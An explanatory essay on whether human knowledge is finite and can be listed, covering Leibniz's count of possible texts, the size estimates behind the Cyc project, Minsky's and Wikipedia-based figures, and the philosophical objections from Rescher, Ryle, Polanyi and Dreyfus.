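# Is Human Knowledge Finite and Listable? The Claim, the Projects That Tested It, and the AI Forecasts Built on It

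## What it means to say that knowledge is finite and can be listed

Some philosophers and computer scientists have held that human knowledge consists of a finite number of facts and ideas, and that somebody with enough patience could write them all down. In the 1690s the philosopher Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz was working out an upper limit on the number of things people could ever state. In 1984 the American computer scientist Douglas Lenat turned the idea into an engineering plan when he started Cyc, a project to enter everyday human knowledge into a computer by hand. If knowledge is finite, and somebody knows both how much there is and how fast a team can enter it, they can divide the amount by the speed to predict when a machine will know what people know. Several forecasts of general AI, meaning AI that is competent at most intellectual tasks, including unfamiliar ones, rely on some version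 of this calculation.

### Finite and enumerable

A set is finite if counting its members comes to an end. It is enumerable if its members can be put in a numbered list, which may be endless. The Open Logic Project's *Enumerations and Enumerable Sets*, part of a free textbook on logic, adds the condition that every member must appear at some finite position. The endless list 1, 2, 3, … meets this condition because every number has a definite place, with 76, for example, in the 76th position. The list 1, 3, 5, …, 2, 4, 6, … contains the same numbers but fails because infinitely many odd numbers come before 2.

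Sentences, like whole numbers, can be listed even though there are infinitely many of them. The lecture notes in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Key Computability Concepts* give each symbol of a simple logical language a numerical code, such as 1 for an opening bracket, 2 for a closing bracket and 9 for the letter B. A sentence then becomes a sequence of numbers, which can be turned into a single number. One standard method uses powers of the prime numbers. The string "(B)" has the codes 1, 9 and 2, so its number is 2<sup>1</sup> × 3<sup>9</sup> × 5<sup>2</sup> = 984,150, and anyone who factors 984,150 gets "(B)" back. Since every sentence has its own number, someone who counts upward will eventually reach each of them. They will never finish, because any sentence can be made longer by putting "Jane believes that" in front.

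Capping the length of the strings makes the list finite, but not necessarily short. An alphabet of 30 symbols allows 30<sup>100</sup> strings of 100 symbols, a number with 148 digits, and nearly all of the strings are gibberish. A forecast needs a stock of knowledge that is not only finite but small enough for somebody to get through.

### Sayable, known, recorded

People who call knowledge finite may be talking about what a language can express, what one person knows, or what humanity has recorded. The three differ greatly in size.

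The number of statements a language can express has something like 148 digits, and it counts the false statements as well as the true ones. One person's knowledge must be far smaller. *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (Lenat and Feigenbaum, 1987), which made the best-known case for Cyc, puts it at about a million concepts and points out that a person has only some 200,000 hours between birth and the age of 21 to learn them. What humanity has recorded is much larger than what one person knows, and most of it is detail about particular things. In *Evaluating revolutions in artificial intelligence from a human perspective*, the computer scientist Kenneth Forbus remarks that nobody has memorised all the named places on Earth plus all the people in Wikipedia, and cites Google's store, which in 2019 held 70 billion facts about more than a billion things.

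The recorded stock of knowledge does not contain all of the personal stock. Writers leave out common sense that they assume every reader has, such as the fact that nobody can be in two places at once. Some of what people know may also be impossible to put into words. Even Lenat and Marcus (2023), who defend writing knowledge down in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, concede that English may be unable to express what a cat looks like or how to use a can opener. Counting an encyclopedia's articles therefore doesn't measure everything its readers know.

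### What a knowledge base contains

A knowledge base stores statements about the world in a form that a program can search and reason over. For example, Fido, a dog in Cyc's technology overview (2021), is an entity, one thing that the store has a record for. "Fido is a dog" is a fact, a single statement about an entity. Many stores write facts as triples of subject, relation and value, such as (Fido, is a, dog). Dog is a concept, a general idea with its own record; early papers on Cyc call such a record a "frame". "All dogs are mammals" is a rule, which applies to every dog. Cyc's staff call anything they enter, whether a fact or a rule, an "assertion".

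*Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026), a paper on when people are justified in relying on AI systems, formally defines a knowledge base as K = ⟨D, F, R, t⟩, where D is a domain of possible statements, F is the set of stored facts from that domain, R is the set of rules, and t is the time. Everything that follows from F and R makes up the closure, which is the smallest set that contains the facts and to which the rules can add nothing more.

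Suppose the store holds one fact, "Fido is a dog", and three rules: dogs are mammals, mammals are animals, and mammals have heads. A program goes through the rules and adds every conclusion whose conditions it already has. The first pass yields "Fido is a mammal". The second yields "Fido is an animal" and "Fido has a head". The third yields nothing, so the program stops with four statements about Fido, up from one. A second dog adds one entry to the store and four statements to the closure. With a thousand dogs, the store has 1,003 entries and the closure has 4,000 statements about dogs.

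In this textbook version, a new fact can add conclusions but never remove any. Cyc works differently because nearly all its rules hold only by default. From "dogs have four legs," Cyc infers that Fido has four legs, until someone enters that he has three. Adding a fact to Cyc can therefore remove conclusions as well as add them.

### Stored facts and implied facts

The people who write Cyc's entries use this difference as much as they can. According to Cyc's *Frequently Asked Questions*, they would not enter "All horses have heads", because "All mammals have heads" already covers horses. Lenat and Marcus describe the process. A staff member reads a sentence such as "The horse was led into the barn while its head was still wet", notices that only common sense connects the wet head with the horse, and writes down that horses have heads and barns do not. The staff then look for the most general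 version that is still true by default. For example, they generalize "Different horses don't share a leg" to "different physical objects don't share physical parts", but no further, because different objects often do share a price or a country of origin.

The most striking example in the same paper is how Cyc works out that Bullwinkle the Moose and Mickey Mouse are not the same individual. Cyc could look this up in a table of pairs of individuals, but the table would need more than 10<sup>20</sup> entries. It could use the rule that no mouse is a moose, but similar rules for the 10,000 most common kinds of living thing would number about a hundred million, or just under 50 million if mouse–moose and moose–mouse count as one. Cyc's staff instead pointed Cyc to the Linnaean taxonomy, the tree in which biologists group species, and added one rule: for any two groups, if neither is a branch of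 the other, assume that they have no members in common.

The rule works only with the tree, which has to place each of the 10,000 kinds, so about ten thousand entries replaced fifty million. Saying that one rule replaced a hundred million slightly overstates the saving. Lenat and Marcus say that this type of generalisation kept the work to a few million person-hours instead of a trillion.

A large store of facts can imply far more facts than it contains. *Controlling Search in Very large Commonsense Knowledge Bases* (2016) reports that a request to Cyc for all the kinds of person returns more than 6,700 answers, because the program follows chains of "is a kind of" links from one concept to the next. Lenat and Marcus estimate that one step of reasoning from Cyc's tens of millions of entries would produce tens of billions of new conclusions, and that a few more steps would produce trillions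 of trillions. *DELE* (2024), a paper on filling gaps in knowledge bases, notes that the closure, meaning everything the store implies, is usually infinite even though the store is finite. In a logic that has the word "or", for example, if Fido is a dog, then Fido is a dog or a cat, and a dog or a cat or a teapot, and so on. The same paper gets a finite closure by admitting only statements in seven standard forms. One of these has three slots for concepts, so 10,000 concepts allow at most 10<sup>12</sup> statements of that form.

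Implied facts need no storage, but deriving them takes time. Cyc once had a general-purpose reasoner that could in principle derive anything that followed from its stored facts. Lenat reports that the team switched it off after more than a million requests in a row had timed out. Cyc now uses over 1,100 specialised reasoners instead, one of which stores conclusions in advance. When asked whether Austin is in the Milky Way, Cyc looks up the answer rather than following dozens of "located in" links. Which facts are stored and which are left implied therefore depends partly on how quickly the system needs to answer.

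The size of a store therefore depends partly on what is counted. Cyc's overview reports about 1.5 million concepts and more than 25 million rules and assertions. Both figures are far smaller than Google's 70 billion facts, but Cyc's staff deliberately leave out most facts about individuals. They regard birthdays and share prices as data that a program can fetch from elsewhere. A total for human knowledge means little unless we also know what counts as an item, how general the rules are, and what the program can work out for itself.

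Trained models have no entries to count. A large language model stores what it has learned in its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Lenat and Marcus place such models at the opposite extreme from Cyc because essentially none of their knowledge is explicit.

### From a finite store to a forecast

The argument that turns a claim about knowledge into a forecast about AI has three premises.

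1. The store is small. What people know comes to a number of items that a project could handle.
2. The store can be filled. People, or programs that read, can get the items into a machine at a known rate.
3. A filled store yields general ability. A machine that has the knowledge will be able to do what people do with it.

Lenat and Feigenbaum's paper contains all three. They proposed a store of under a million frames, explaining, "That's about all that people know!" They expected filling it to take about two person-centuries, $50 million and a decade, which works out at 5,000 frames per person per year, or about twenty each working day. They thought that 20 to 50 per cent of the million would be enough to start with, and that after the decade of hand entry the machine would learn faster by reading, for roughly another decade, until it had human-level breadth and depth of knowledge. After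 that, they thought, nobody could tell it anything new and it would have to make its own discoveries.

The third premise is the most important and the least argued for. Lenat and Feigenbaum supported it with their "Knowledge is All There Is Hypothesis", which holds that intelligent behaviour requires no sophisticated method of reasoning that is still unknown, because strategies for reasoning are themselves pieces of knowledge and can be stored with everything else. Their evidence came from expert systems, which had simple reasoning methods and did well within narrow fields because of the rules that specialists had supplied. Cyc was meant to test whether the same would hold for all fields at once. Lenat and Feigenbaum saw overwhelming evidence that a program needs a great deal of knowledge to perform a complex task well, but only "suggestive evidence" that anyone could carry out the whole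 programme before 2000.

The premises can fail separately. A stock of knowledge might be small but still impossible to enter if people cannot put what they know into words. A machine might hold all of it and answer questions well, yet fail when a situation calls for something other than an answer. The first premise holds only if the machine can derive the implied facts that its builders chose not to enter.

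Lenat accepted all three premises and concluded that people can write human knowledge down as a finite list, and that a machine with the list will go on to develop general ability. Critics of his project reply that knowledge by its nature can't be put in a list, however long the list or clever its rules. A third view is that knowledge has a limit, possibly quite a low one, but that a machine has to learn it because nobody can write it all down.

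## The case that human knowledge fits a finite list

The nearest thing to a proof on Lenat's side of the argument is Leibniz's *De l'horison de la doctrine humaine* ("On the Horizon of Human Knowledge"), written between 1693 and 1701. Leibniz set out to show that people can state only a finite number of truths. He started from Archimedes' claim that he could easily express a number greater than all the grains of sand. In a short Latin version, which David Forman translated in 2017 as *The Horizon of Everything Human …*, Leibniz remarks that every grain could supply many truths and falsehoods. The truths must therefore far outnumber the grains, but he thought he could put a limit on them too.

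Leibniz counted only what people can put in writing. He left out dreams, confused feelings, and the shades of colour, taste and pain for which people have too few words. So he called his subject the horizon of human *doctrine*, meaning what people can state, rather than of human thought.

### Leibniz's count

Leibniz counts strings of letters. He takes an alphabet of 24 letters, spells numbers out as words, and ignores accents, spaces and punctuation, so that a sentence or a whole book becomes one very long word. There are 24 words of one letter, 24 × 24 = 576 of two letters, 13,824 of three, and 24<sup>n</sup> of n letters. Most of them are gibberish, which does no harm, because he only wants a number that the truths can't exceed. Adding up every length from one letter to n letters gives

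(24<sup>n+1</sup> − 24) / 23.

For n = 2 this is 13,800 / 23 = 600, which is 24 + 576.

He then needs a maximum length for a statement. He tries a page of 20,000 letters, but drops that limit because single sentences in some legal documents run on for several sheets. He settles on the longest text that anyone could read in a lifetime. He imagines a man who reads 100 sheets a day, with 100,000 letters on each, and lives for a thousand years. As far as he knew, only the alchemist Artephius had lived longer. This man would read 10 million letters a day, 3.65 billion a year and 3.65 trillion in his life.

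Setting n to 3.65 trillion gives the number of strings, which Leibniz rounds up to make it easier to write. He replaces 24 with 25, or 5<sup>2</sup>, which gives a power of 5 with the exponent doubled. Then he replaces the 5 with 10. The result is 1 followed by 7.3 trillion zeros. Without the rounding, the number has about five trillion digits. Every true statement that a person could read is among these strings, so the number of such truths is finite.

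Leibniz calculated that 20,000 scribes could write this number in about 37 years if each filled a thousand pages a year with ten thousand zeros to a page, and that a thousand printing presses could do it in two years. Those times are only for writing the number, and nobody could write out a list with that many entries.

Forman, in *Leibniz on Human Finitude, Progress, and Eternal Recurrence*, reconstructs the argument and notes that truths presumably make up only a tiny fraction of the strings, the rest being falsehoods and an even larger amount of nonsense. Someone who had the whole list would learn nothing from it, because it contains both "Fido is a dog" and "Fido is not a dog" without marking which is true. Leibniz's number is a limit on possible statements. It gives almost no help in estimating the number of facts, which anyone planning to fill a store of knowledge would need.

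Leibniz also saw that a finite stock of statements need not run out. If people produced even one new statement every million years, they would eventually use them all up, and every later sermon, poem and novel would repeat an old one word for word. But he doubted that people would keep up any steady pace. New statements might become increasingly hard to find, so that the stock shrinks for ever without reaching zero, as the gap between a hyperbola and its asymptote does.

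Forman raises an objection that Leibniz didn't address, which is that one string can express many truths. "I am hungry" states a different fact for each speaker and each hour, and the same letters might mean something else in another possible language. If there are infinitely many contexts or languages, a finite number of strings could carry infinitely many truths. A writer can remove the dependence on speaker and time by replacing "I" with a name and adding a date, and 3.65 trillion letters leave plenty of room to do so. The builders of a knowledge base can also choose one language and keep to it. The objection weakens Leibniz's claim about truths in general, but it does little to weaken the claim that what people can write down in a given language is finite.

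### An alphabet of thoughts

To make a finite list short, a builder needs a way to produce many ideas from a few. Leibniz also had a plan for this, which the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus describes in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), a book that attacks the whole tradition. Leibniz held that to understand a concept is to break it into simpler ones. He reasoned that this process has to stop somewhere, so there must be ultimate simple ideas from which people build all the others. He imagined "a kind of alphabet of human thoughts", with characters whose connections and order would match those of the objects they stood for.

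A list of simple ideas could be much shorter than a list of everything they combine to form. For example, 100 simple ideas would form 4,950 pairs, 161,700 triples, and more than four million combinations of up to four, but the list would need only the 100 ideas and the rules for combining them. Leibniz never completed such an alphabet, so nobody can say how long it would be.

Lenat and Feigenbaum proposed a looser version of the same idea. They picked out the metaphors in a lead story from the *Wall Street Journal* of April 7, 1987, about a legal fight between two oil companies. Texaco had "lost" a ruling in a "battle", and the Supreme Court had "dismantled" its protection and pushed it to the "brink" of bankruptcy. They said that almost every sentence in ordinary prose is like this, and that a program without the underlying knowledge could not make sense of them. They also argued that the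 layers of metaphor "bottom out" in physical notions such as up, down, inside, pain, cold, movement and death. If that is right, a machine with these notions and a good supply of analogies can understand much abstract language without a separate entry for each phrase. They gave no count of these notions either, and estimated the size of the whole store of knowledge in other ways.

### The small estimates

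In 1968 Marvin Minsky, who led AI research at MIT, asked how much knowledge a machine would need for humanlike intelligence. Dreyfus quotes his answer at length. Minsky went through what an ordinary person knows, including the properties and uses of several thousand everyday things. He also counted thousands of facts about each of tens of people, "hundreds of 'facts' about hundreds of people", and tens of facts about each of thousands of people. He thought one could find fewer than ten areas with more than ten thousand "links" each. He concluded that a machine would need about 100,000 elements of knowledge to behave sensibly in ordinary situations, and that a million, if properly organised, should be enough for a very great intelligence. He invited anyone who was unconvinced to multiply the figures by ten.

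The 100,000 comes from ten areas of 10,000 facts each. A hundred facts about each of a hundred people is 10,000, as is a thousand facts about each of ten people or ten facts about each of a thousand. But this calculation uses one hundred for "hundreds" and ten for "tens". If "hundreds" means three hundred, the first category has 300 × 300, or 90,000, facts, which is nine times as many. Minsky's offer to multiply by ten therefore roughly matches the error his wording allows.

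Lenat and Feigenbaum arrived at their total of about a million concepts by three sums.

- They credited the first to their own project, Cyc. An encyclopedia of 30,000 articles, at 30 frames (concepts) per article, needs 900,000 frames.
- They took another from EDR, a Japanese project to build an electronic dictionary. It allows one frame for each of 200,000 words in each of "a few" languages. Five languages make a million, and three make 600,000.
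- They credited the last to Minsky. A person who lays down four long-term memories an hour from birth to adulthood, over 200,000 hours, ends up with 800,000.

(Twenty-one years is nearer 184,000 hours, which lowers the last result to about 736,000.) Lenat and Feigenbaum expected readers to find the total insulting. They noted that counting the connections between brain cells, or the pixels in a person's mental images, would give far more than a million. They set both methods aside because nobody knew how the brain stores memories and psychologists disagreed about whether mental images are real. They proposed settling the matter by building the store and seeing how big it became.

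Minsky's estimate rose over time. In an article for *Communications of the ACM*, he reasoned that perhaps a thousand of our most common words each have links to thousands of other concepts, which makes millions of units for language alone. In a 2005 draft of a book chapter, *Part VI. Common Sense*, he supposed that a person might know a million things in each important "realm", such as the social or the spatial. He reasoned that one can easily think of a dozen realms but hardly a hundred, so a machine that reasons like a person might need "a few dozen millions" of items. That is hundreds of times his 1968 figure for ordinary sense. The chapter's arithmetic is uneven. Thousands of words with up to a thousand links each do come to a million or more. For the social realm, however, he lists thousands of facts about tens of people, hundreds about hundreds, and tens about as many as a thousand.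 Taken at their low end, these come to about 30,000, well short of a million.

Second-hand versions of the estimate have changed too. In *What Computers Still Can't Do*, a later edition of his book, Dreyfus (1992) writes that Minsky had hoped it was just a question of "cataloging 10 million facts". That is the larger 1968 figure multiplied by the optional factor of ten.

### Yes-or-no items and encyclopedia articles

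Two later projects started to make the list, or at least to sort out what would go on it. Chris McKinstry, a Canadian AI researcher who ran a project called Mindpixel from 2000 to 2005, gathered about 80,000 propositions that anyone could answer with a yes or a no, such as "Is Earth a planet?" and "Is the sun bigger than my foot?" He called each one a mindpixel and proposed to measure how human a machine is by its answers. This is about the plainest form that a list of knowledge can take, and it is very compact. Each answer takes one bit, so all 80,000 would fit in ten kilobytes. But the collection is a sample of what people know, and its size doesn't show how many such questions there are.

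A Wikipedia editor who goes by Emijrp did try to estimate a total. For each branch of knowledge, Emijrp looked up or guessed how many things it contains, decided how many deserve an encyclopedia article, and added up the results. The Oxford Internet Institute's blog post *Can we count the sum of all human knowledge?* lists some of the categories: 21,000 known drugs, 6,900 languages, 8,000 sports, and 97 million songs. When the English Wikipedia reached five million articles in 2015, Quartz's *Wikipedia now has five million articles* put Emijrp's estimate at about 104 million articles.

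The total depends heavily on the choice of what to include. Songs alone would almost fill it, and the count includes 44.7 million science articles, so most songs cannot be in it. The blogger Mad Mitch (2015) complained that the science figure left out physics and meteorology, and asked what units could measure all human knowledge. Other Wikipedia editors made similar complaints. Early in the project, one editor cut the allowance for literature to 50 million to keep the total at 130 million. Another pointed out that the count used an estimate of 8.7 million species, though biologists had described fewer than two million, and that undescribed species are not human knowledge. Asteroids can each have an article or share a few long lists. Some editors guessed that the true total was between 500 million and a billion.

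Emijrp's figure of 104 million is meant to count each subject once, but Wikipedia often has articles on the same subject in many languages. The Pew Research Center (2026) counts more than 66 million Wikipedia articles across all languages as of December 2025. Because that total includes these repeats, it doesn't show that Wikipedia covers nearly two thirds of the 104 million subjects.

### Whether the estimates agree

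| Estimate | Figure | Unit | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leibniz, 1690s | at most 1 followed by 7.3 trillion zeros | strings of letters, true, false or meaningless | everything people could write and read |
| Minsky, 1968 | 100,000 to 1 million, or ten times that | elements or "links" | one person's knowledge |
| Lenat and Feigenbaum, 1987, from an encyclopedia | 900,000 | concepts | a 30,000-article encyclopedia |
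| Lenat and Feigenbaum, from a dictionary | 200,000 for each of a few languages | concepts, one per word | the vocabulary of several languages |
| Lenat and Feigenbaum, from hours lived | about 800,000 | long-term memories | one person's life up to adulthood |
| McKinstry, 2000–2005 | about 80,000 collected | yes-or-no propositions | a sample, with no claim to be complete |
| Minsky, 2005 | a few dozen million | items of knowledge | one person's common sense |
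| Emijrp, as of 2015 | about 104 million | encyclopedia articles | subjects that deserve an article |

Lenat and Feigenbaum called their three sums independent and took it as support that all three came out near a million. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because each sum depends on a chosen multiplier, and a reasonable change to any of them changes the answer greatly. The dictionary sum counts the same concept again in different languages, but most people speak only one or two, and "dog" is the same concept in Japanese and English. Counting each concept once lowers that sum to about 200,000. Another sum uses a guess of four memories an hour. One an hour would give 200,000, and twenty would give four million.

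The encyclopedia sum depends on which encyclopedia one picks. At 30 concepts per article, the English Wikipedia of 2015 would need 150 million concepts, and Emijrp's 104 million articles would need about three billion. Lenat and Feigenbaum have a fair reply. As an encyclopedia grows, its articles cover more particular things, so the number of new concepts per article should drop far below 30. Wikipedia's five-millionth English article, for example, was about a rare Australian shrub, *Persoonia terminalis*, and somebody who already has the concepts of shrub, flower and Australia needs hardly any new ones to understand it. The reply seems right, but it means the figure of 30 holds only for small encyclopedias, so the result depends heavily on the choice of one with 30,000 articles.

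The estimates also count different things. A memory can be personal, such as one of last Tuesday's lunch. Lenat and Feigenbaum say that much of what people learn while growing up is specific to their own home, family and friends. None of that belongs in a store of shared common sense. A concept has many facts attached to it. Cyc has 25 million rules and assertions on 1.5 million concepts, or about 17 per concept. At that rate a million concepts would mean some 17 million statements, which is well above Minsky's million "elements" of 1968 and not far from his few dozen million of 2005. The later match isn't independent evidence, because Minsky credits Cyc with inspiring many of the ideas in his 2005 chapter. The unit also changes within the 1987 paper, where the million is a number of frames in one place, "concepts (experiences, objects, processes, patterns,...)" in another, and includes facts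 and rules of thumb in a third.

So the agreement on exactly a million is largely a coincidence of the chosen multipliers. The rough size is better supported. Apart from McKinstry's sample, every estimate of what one person knows falls between 100,000 and a few dozen million. That range is wide for planning a schedule, but even its top is tiny compared with Leibniz's limit.

### Short lives and slow learning

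The best argument for that rough size is that people live for a limited time and learn slowly. If someone learns at most r items an hour for T hours, they can't have learned more than r × T items, however their brain stores them. A 21-year-old has lived about 200,000 hours, so learning ten million items by that age would take fifty an hour, day and night. Learning a billion would take more than one every second. An 80-year-old has lived about 700,000 hours, which raises the limit by a factor of three and a half.

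This argument is strong because even if the guess about r is wrong by a factor of ten, a large organisation could still store the total and perhaps even enter it. The psychologist Thomas Landauer's measurements of memory, which Minsky cites, also point to a slow rate. The store of common sense that Lenat wanted would be smaller than a person's whole memory, because it could leave out everything private.

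Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a philosopher who worked on machine translation, took the opposite view. He thought giving a computer a universal encyclopedia was hopeless because the number of facts people know is "in a certain very pregnant sense, infinite". In one way he was clearly right. Anybody who can count knows that 1,001 is more than 1,000, that 1,002 is more than 1,001, and so on without end. But nobody learned these facts one by one, because life is finite. They follow from a rule that a child learns once. Somebody who believes in the finite list can therefore grant that people know infinitely many facts and say that nearly all of them are implied by what is on the list. Lenat and Feigenbaum similarly note that a million entries allow a trillion one-step inferences from pairs.

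The limit applies to one person. The world's some eight billion people know different things, and at 800,000 memories each they would have about 6 × 10<sup>15</sup> in total. That number has 16 digits, compared with trillions of digits for Leibniz's, and many of the memories it counts would be duplicates or trivial.

The calculation may miss two kinds of knowledge. The first is innate. Lenat and Feigenbaum concede that evolution has supplied brains well suited to learning simple facts about the world, and senses that pick out edges, shapes and motion before any learning starts. The sum leaves this out because it takes up no hours of a person's life. The second is bodily skill. In *Part VI. Common Sense*, Minsky explains that picking up a telephone involves finding it, planning the grip, and slowing the hand before it hits. He writes that an "immense amount" of such knowledge sits in the spinal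 cord, cerebellum and brain, in systems so inaccessible that people can scarcely begin to think about them. People do spend hours learning these skills, so the time limit still applies, if skills can be counted as items at all.

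## The case that knowledge cannot be put in a list

The argument that a person can learn only a limited amount in a lifetime assumes that what people learn can be divided into countable items. Some philosophers deny this. Others accept it but argue that even a complete list of statements would leave something out, such as facts that no language can express, the skill to use a fact, a sense of which facts matter at a given moment, or ideas that nobody has had yet. Most of these arguments, if correct, rule out only machines that work from a hand-written list, though a few critics thought they had ruled out every machine.

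### More facts than sentences

The American philosopher Nicholas Rescher (2006), in *How Much Can Be Known?*, starts from Leibniz's count of possible texts and argues as follows.

1. To know that something is so, a person must be able to put it into words.
2. Anything in words is a finite string of symbols, and such strings are enumerable.
3. Facts are not enumerable.
4. So there are more facts than anyone could ever state, and some facts that nobody can know.

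The third premise is the controversial one. Rescher (2019), in *Quantitative Epistemology*, supports it by pointing to quantities that vary continuously. If a metre-long metal rod is warmer at one end, there is a fact about the temperature at every point along it, and no list can contain all the points. A supposed list of them, written as endless decimals, might begin 0.3141…, 0.2500…, 0.7071…. The first digit of the first number, the second digit of the second, and so on are 3, 5, 7, …. Replacing each of these digits with 5, or with 4 if it is already 5, gives a new number that begins 0.545. It differs from the first number in the first place, from the second in the second place, and so on, so it marks a point that is not on the list. The mathematician Georg Cantor published this method in 1891, and it works on any list.

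Rescher concludes that one person knows a finite number of things, that a language can state at most an endless but listable number of truths, and that no list, even an endless one, could include every fact. Following the philosopher Patrick Grim, he adds that "all the facts" may not even be a coherent collection. For every group of facts there is a further fact about that group, such as whether it includes the fact that snow is white. But any collection has more possible groups than members, so no collection could hold a different fact for each of its groups.

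*CYC* (Lenat 1995) partly answers Rescher, though Lenat wasn't writing about him. It describes functions that name things without a new entry for each. Cyc's staff could write LiquidForm(nitrogen) and make statements about it without creating a concept called "liquid nitrogen". With 1,000 substances and three functions for solid, liquid and gas, 1,003 entries give 3,000 names. Functions can also be applied to the results of other functions, so a finite store can refer to endlessly many things. But the names are still strings of symbols, so the store leaves out Rescher's unstatable facts.

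Because of these functions, Lenat called the exact number of concepts a "red herring", and he thought the same of the number of assertions. A general assertion that occupations seldom overlap, like the rule for groups of species, saved the staff from entering about a million assertions such as "Surgeons are rarely masons". They wanted the store they could build fastest, whatever its size. That is sensible engineering, but it weakens the calculations that produced the figure of a million concepts. If the count depends on what was convenient for the builders, a schedule that divides the count by the speed of entry is based on an uncertain number.

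A machine can act without the unstatable facts. It needs only a close enough value, and a decimal can be as close as anyone likes. A thermometer that reads from 0 to 100 degrees in tenths has 1,001 possible readings, and a heating system needs no others. Small errors sometimes grow, and if the error in a weather forecast doubled every day, ten times the precision would extend the forecast by only a little over three days. But people also measure with finite instruments and speak in finite sentences, so Rescher's limit applies to them too and gives no reason to expect less of a machine than of a person.

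### Skill

Rescher's question is only about factual knowledge, not knowing how to do things. The Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle (1946) thought that knowing how comes before knowing facts. In *Knowing How and Knowing That*, he imagines a clever chess player who tells a stupid opponent every rule, maxim and trick he can think of. The opponent memorises them all and can recite them, but he still plays badly because he doesn't see which maxim fits the position or doesn't know how to apply it.

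Ryle argues that if we tried to fix this by giving him more statements about when and how to use the maxims, we would have to keep adding statements forever. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* sets out one version of his argument roughly as follows:

1. Anyone who does something uses their knowledge of how to do it.
2. Knowing how to do something is nothing more than knowing some statement. (This is the view that Ryle attacks.)
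3. To use a statement, a person must first think of it.
4. Thinking of a statement is itself something that a person does.

By the fourth premise, thinking of a maxim is itself an action, so the player must know how to do it. By the second premise, that knowledge consists in knowing another statement, which he must think of first, and so on without end, so he could never make a move. Since people do make moves, Ryle rejects the second premise.

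He tells a similar story, borrowed from Lewis Carroll, about a pupil who understands the premises of an argument and its conclusion but doesn't see that one follows from the other. The teacher adds another statement, that if the premises are true, the conclusion is true. The pupil accepts that too but still doesn't see that the conclusion follows. No number of extra statements will help, because the pupil lacks the ability to move from one statement to the next.

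Several philosophers have defended the view that Ryle attacks. Carl Ginet rejected the third premise. People leaving a room show that they know turning the knob and pushing opens the door by doing so, without ever thinking of that statement. Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson limited the first premise to things people do on purpose, because a clown who tumbles uses knowledge of how to tumble but a clumsy person who trips does not. If a statement can come to mind without intention, as the sight of a red light does when a driver brakes, the regress stops there. Stanley later proposed that automatic mechanisms end the regress. *Problems with Intellectualism* argues that this proposal cannot account for skilled action in people.

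The reply is simpler for a computer, because a processor doesn't look up a statement about how to add before it adds. Carlotta Pavese, another defender, compares practical knowledge to a program that breaks a task into smaller parts until each part is something the system can just do. Cyc's reasoners can take the step that Carroll's pupil couldn't take because programmers built it into the code. Ryle distinguishes "museum-possession" of knowledge from "workshop-possession", and his example is someone who can recite a table of road distances but can't use it to work out a distance that is missing from the table. He is right that statements do nothing by themselves, but nobody proposed to build a knowledge base without a program to use it.

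The stupid chess player is still a problem, because a program might apply its maxims mechanically and badly. Whether it does has to be tested case by case. If chess programs had this problem, it did not last. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997 with a very fast search and largely handwritten rules for judging positions. But chess has few rules and a clear result. Ryle's other examples of know-how include making good jokes and behaving at funerals, where it is much harder to say what counts as doing well.

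In *Tacit Knowing* (1962), Michael Polanyi starts from the premise that people know things they cannot tell. Cyclists keep their balance without being able to explain how, and some have entirely wrong ideas about it. A written list would leave this knowledge out, because it would contain only what people can tell. Teachers do pass skills on in words, but Polanyi thinks the pupil has to make an effort to follow the instructions, and when that effort succeeds, the pupil has discovered something the teacher could not say.

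He extends the point from muscles to judgement. Any description of a person fits millions of others, yet an acquaintance picks that person out at a glance. The British police had a file of 550 slides of eyes, lips, chins and other features from which a witness could assemble a likeness. If these were 110 versions of each of five features, they would make about 16 billion different faces, more than enough for everyone alive. Even so, the police used the likeness only as one clue among others. Klaus Fuchs, who had passed atomic secrets to the Soviet Union, hesitated over photographs of his suspected accomplice and recognised the man only from a film of him walking.

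If Polanyi is right, programmers who interview experts and write down what they hear should run into trouble, and some did. Dreyfus quotes a team at Rockefeller and Cornell universities that spent years on a program for diagnosing blood diseases and then gave up. The team concluded that experienced physicians recognise patterns from very large numbers of observations and are "unable to spell out in detail how they do it". Polanyi had also written about diagnosis, remarking that textbook symptoms are useless to students who haven't learned to apply them at the bedside. Expert systems did succeed in other narrow fields, so some expertise can be put into words.

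Lenat and Feigenbaum replied that a store of knowledge needs to describe perception, emotion and movement only in enough detail for a program to understand people who perceive, feel and move. This is a good answer for a machine that reads. To follow a news story about a cyclist, it needs to know that cyclists can fall and that falling hurts. A robot that has to ride the bicycle needs to know much more. Polanyi's argument applies only to what people write down, so a machine might still learn to diagnose from cases, as medical students do.

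### Which facts matter now

Dreyfus thought that even perfectly stated facts would be of little use to a program that had no sense of which ones mattered. He imagines a baseball manager whose computer holds every player's record. Late in a game, the manager replaces batter A with batter B, who hits a home run to win it. The team's owner is still angry, because B has the lower batting average. The manager answers that B does better in day games, and this was a day game. The owner replies that B does worse against left-handed pitchers, and the pitcher was left-handed. All these facts are correct, and adding more would not settle the argument.

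Behind the story is an argument that takes Ryle's regress from people to machines.

1. A fact bears on what to do in some situations and not in others.
2. So a program with a list of facts also needs rules for recognising the situation and picking out the facts that bear on it.
3. Those rules, too, apply only in some situations, so the program needs further rules for using them.
4. The series can stop only at facts that mean the same in every situation.
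5. Human affairs do not supply such facts.

Dreyfus concedes that the last premise needs its own argument, and he offers examples. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, had written "I am at home" as a formula about a situation, much as a physicist describes the state of a system. Dreyfus points out that people can be at home while standing in the back yard, and can be inside a house they own without being at home if the furniture hasn't arrived. He also quotes the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu on societies where returning an identical object at once amounts to refusing the gift, so whether the same act is polite or insulting depends on when it is done.

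Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher and computer scientist, made a related point in a long published reply to Lenat and Feigenbaum. He argued that a statement's meaning depends on the circumstances in which somebody uses it. "The train leaves in ten minutes" is useful to someone on the platform, but someone who finds the sentence in a file can't tell which train it refers to or when it leaves.

McCarthy gave Lenat and Feigenbaum a friendlier version of the problem when he commented on a draft of their paper in 1987. Suppose a store covers horses and children's birthday parties but contains nothing that connects the two, and somebody proposes bringing a horse to a party to give rides. The planner then has to decide whether the horse suits children of that age, whether the birthday child gets a special role, whether the others should watch, and what to do about frightened children. McCarthy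 thought that answering these questions meant combining knowledge from both frames, which required logic or something equivalent. He was objecting to how the list was organised, not to lists as such. By 1995 Lenat's team had moved from frames to an extended form of logic, because frames were awkward for expressing even simple facts such as "Austin is between Dallas and San Antonio".

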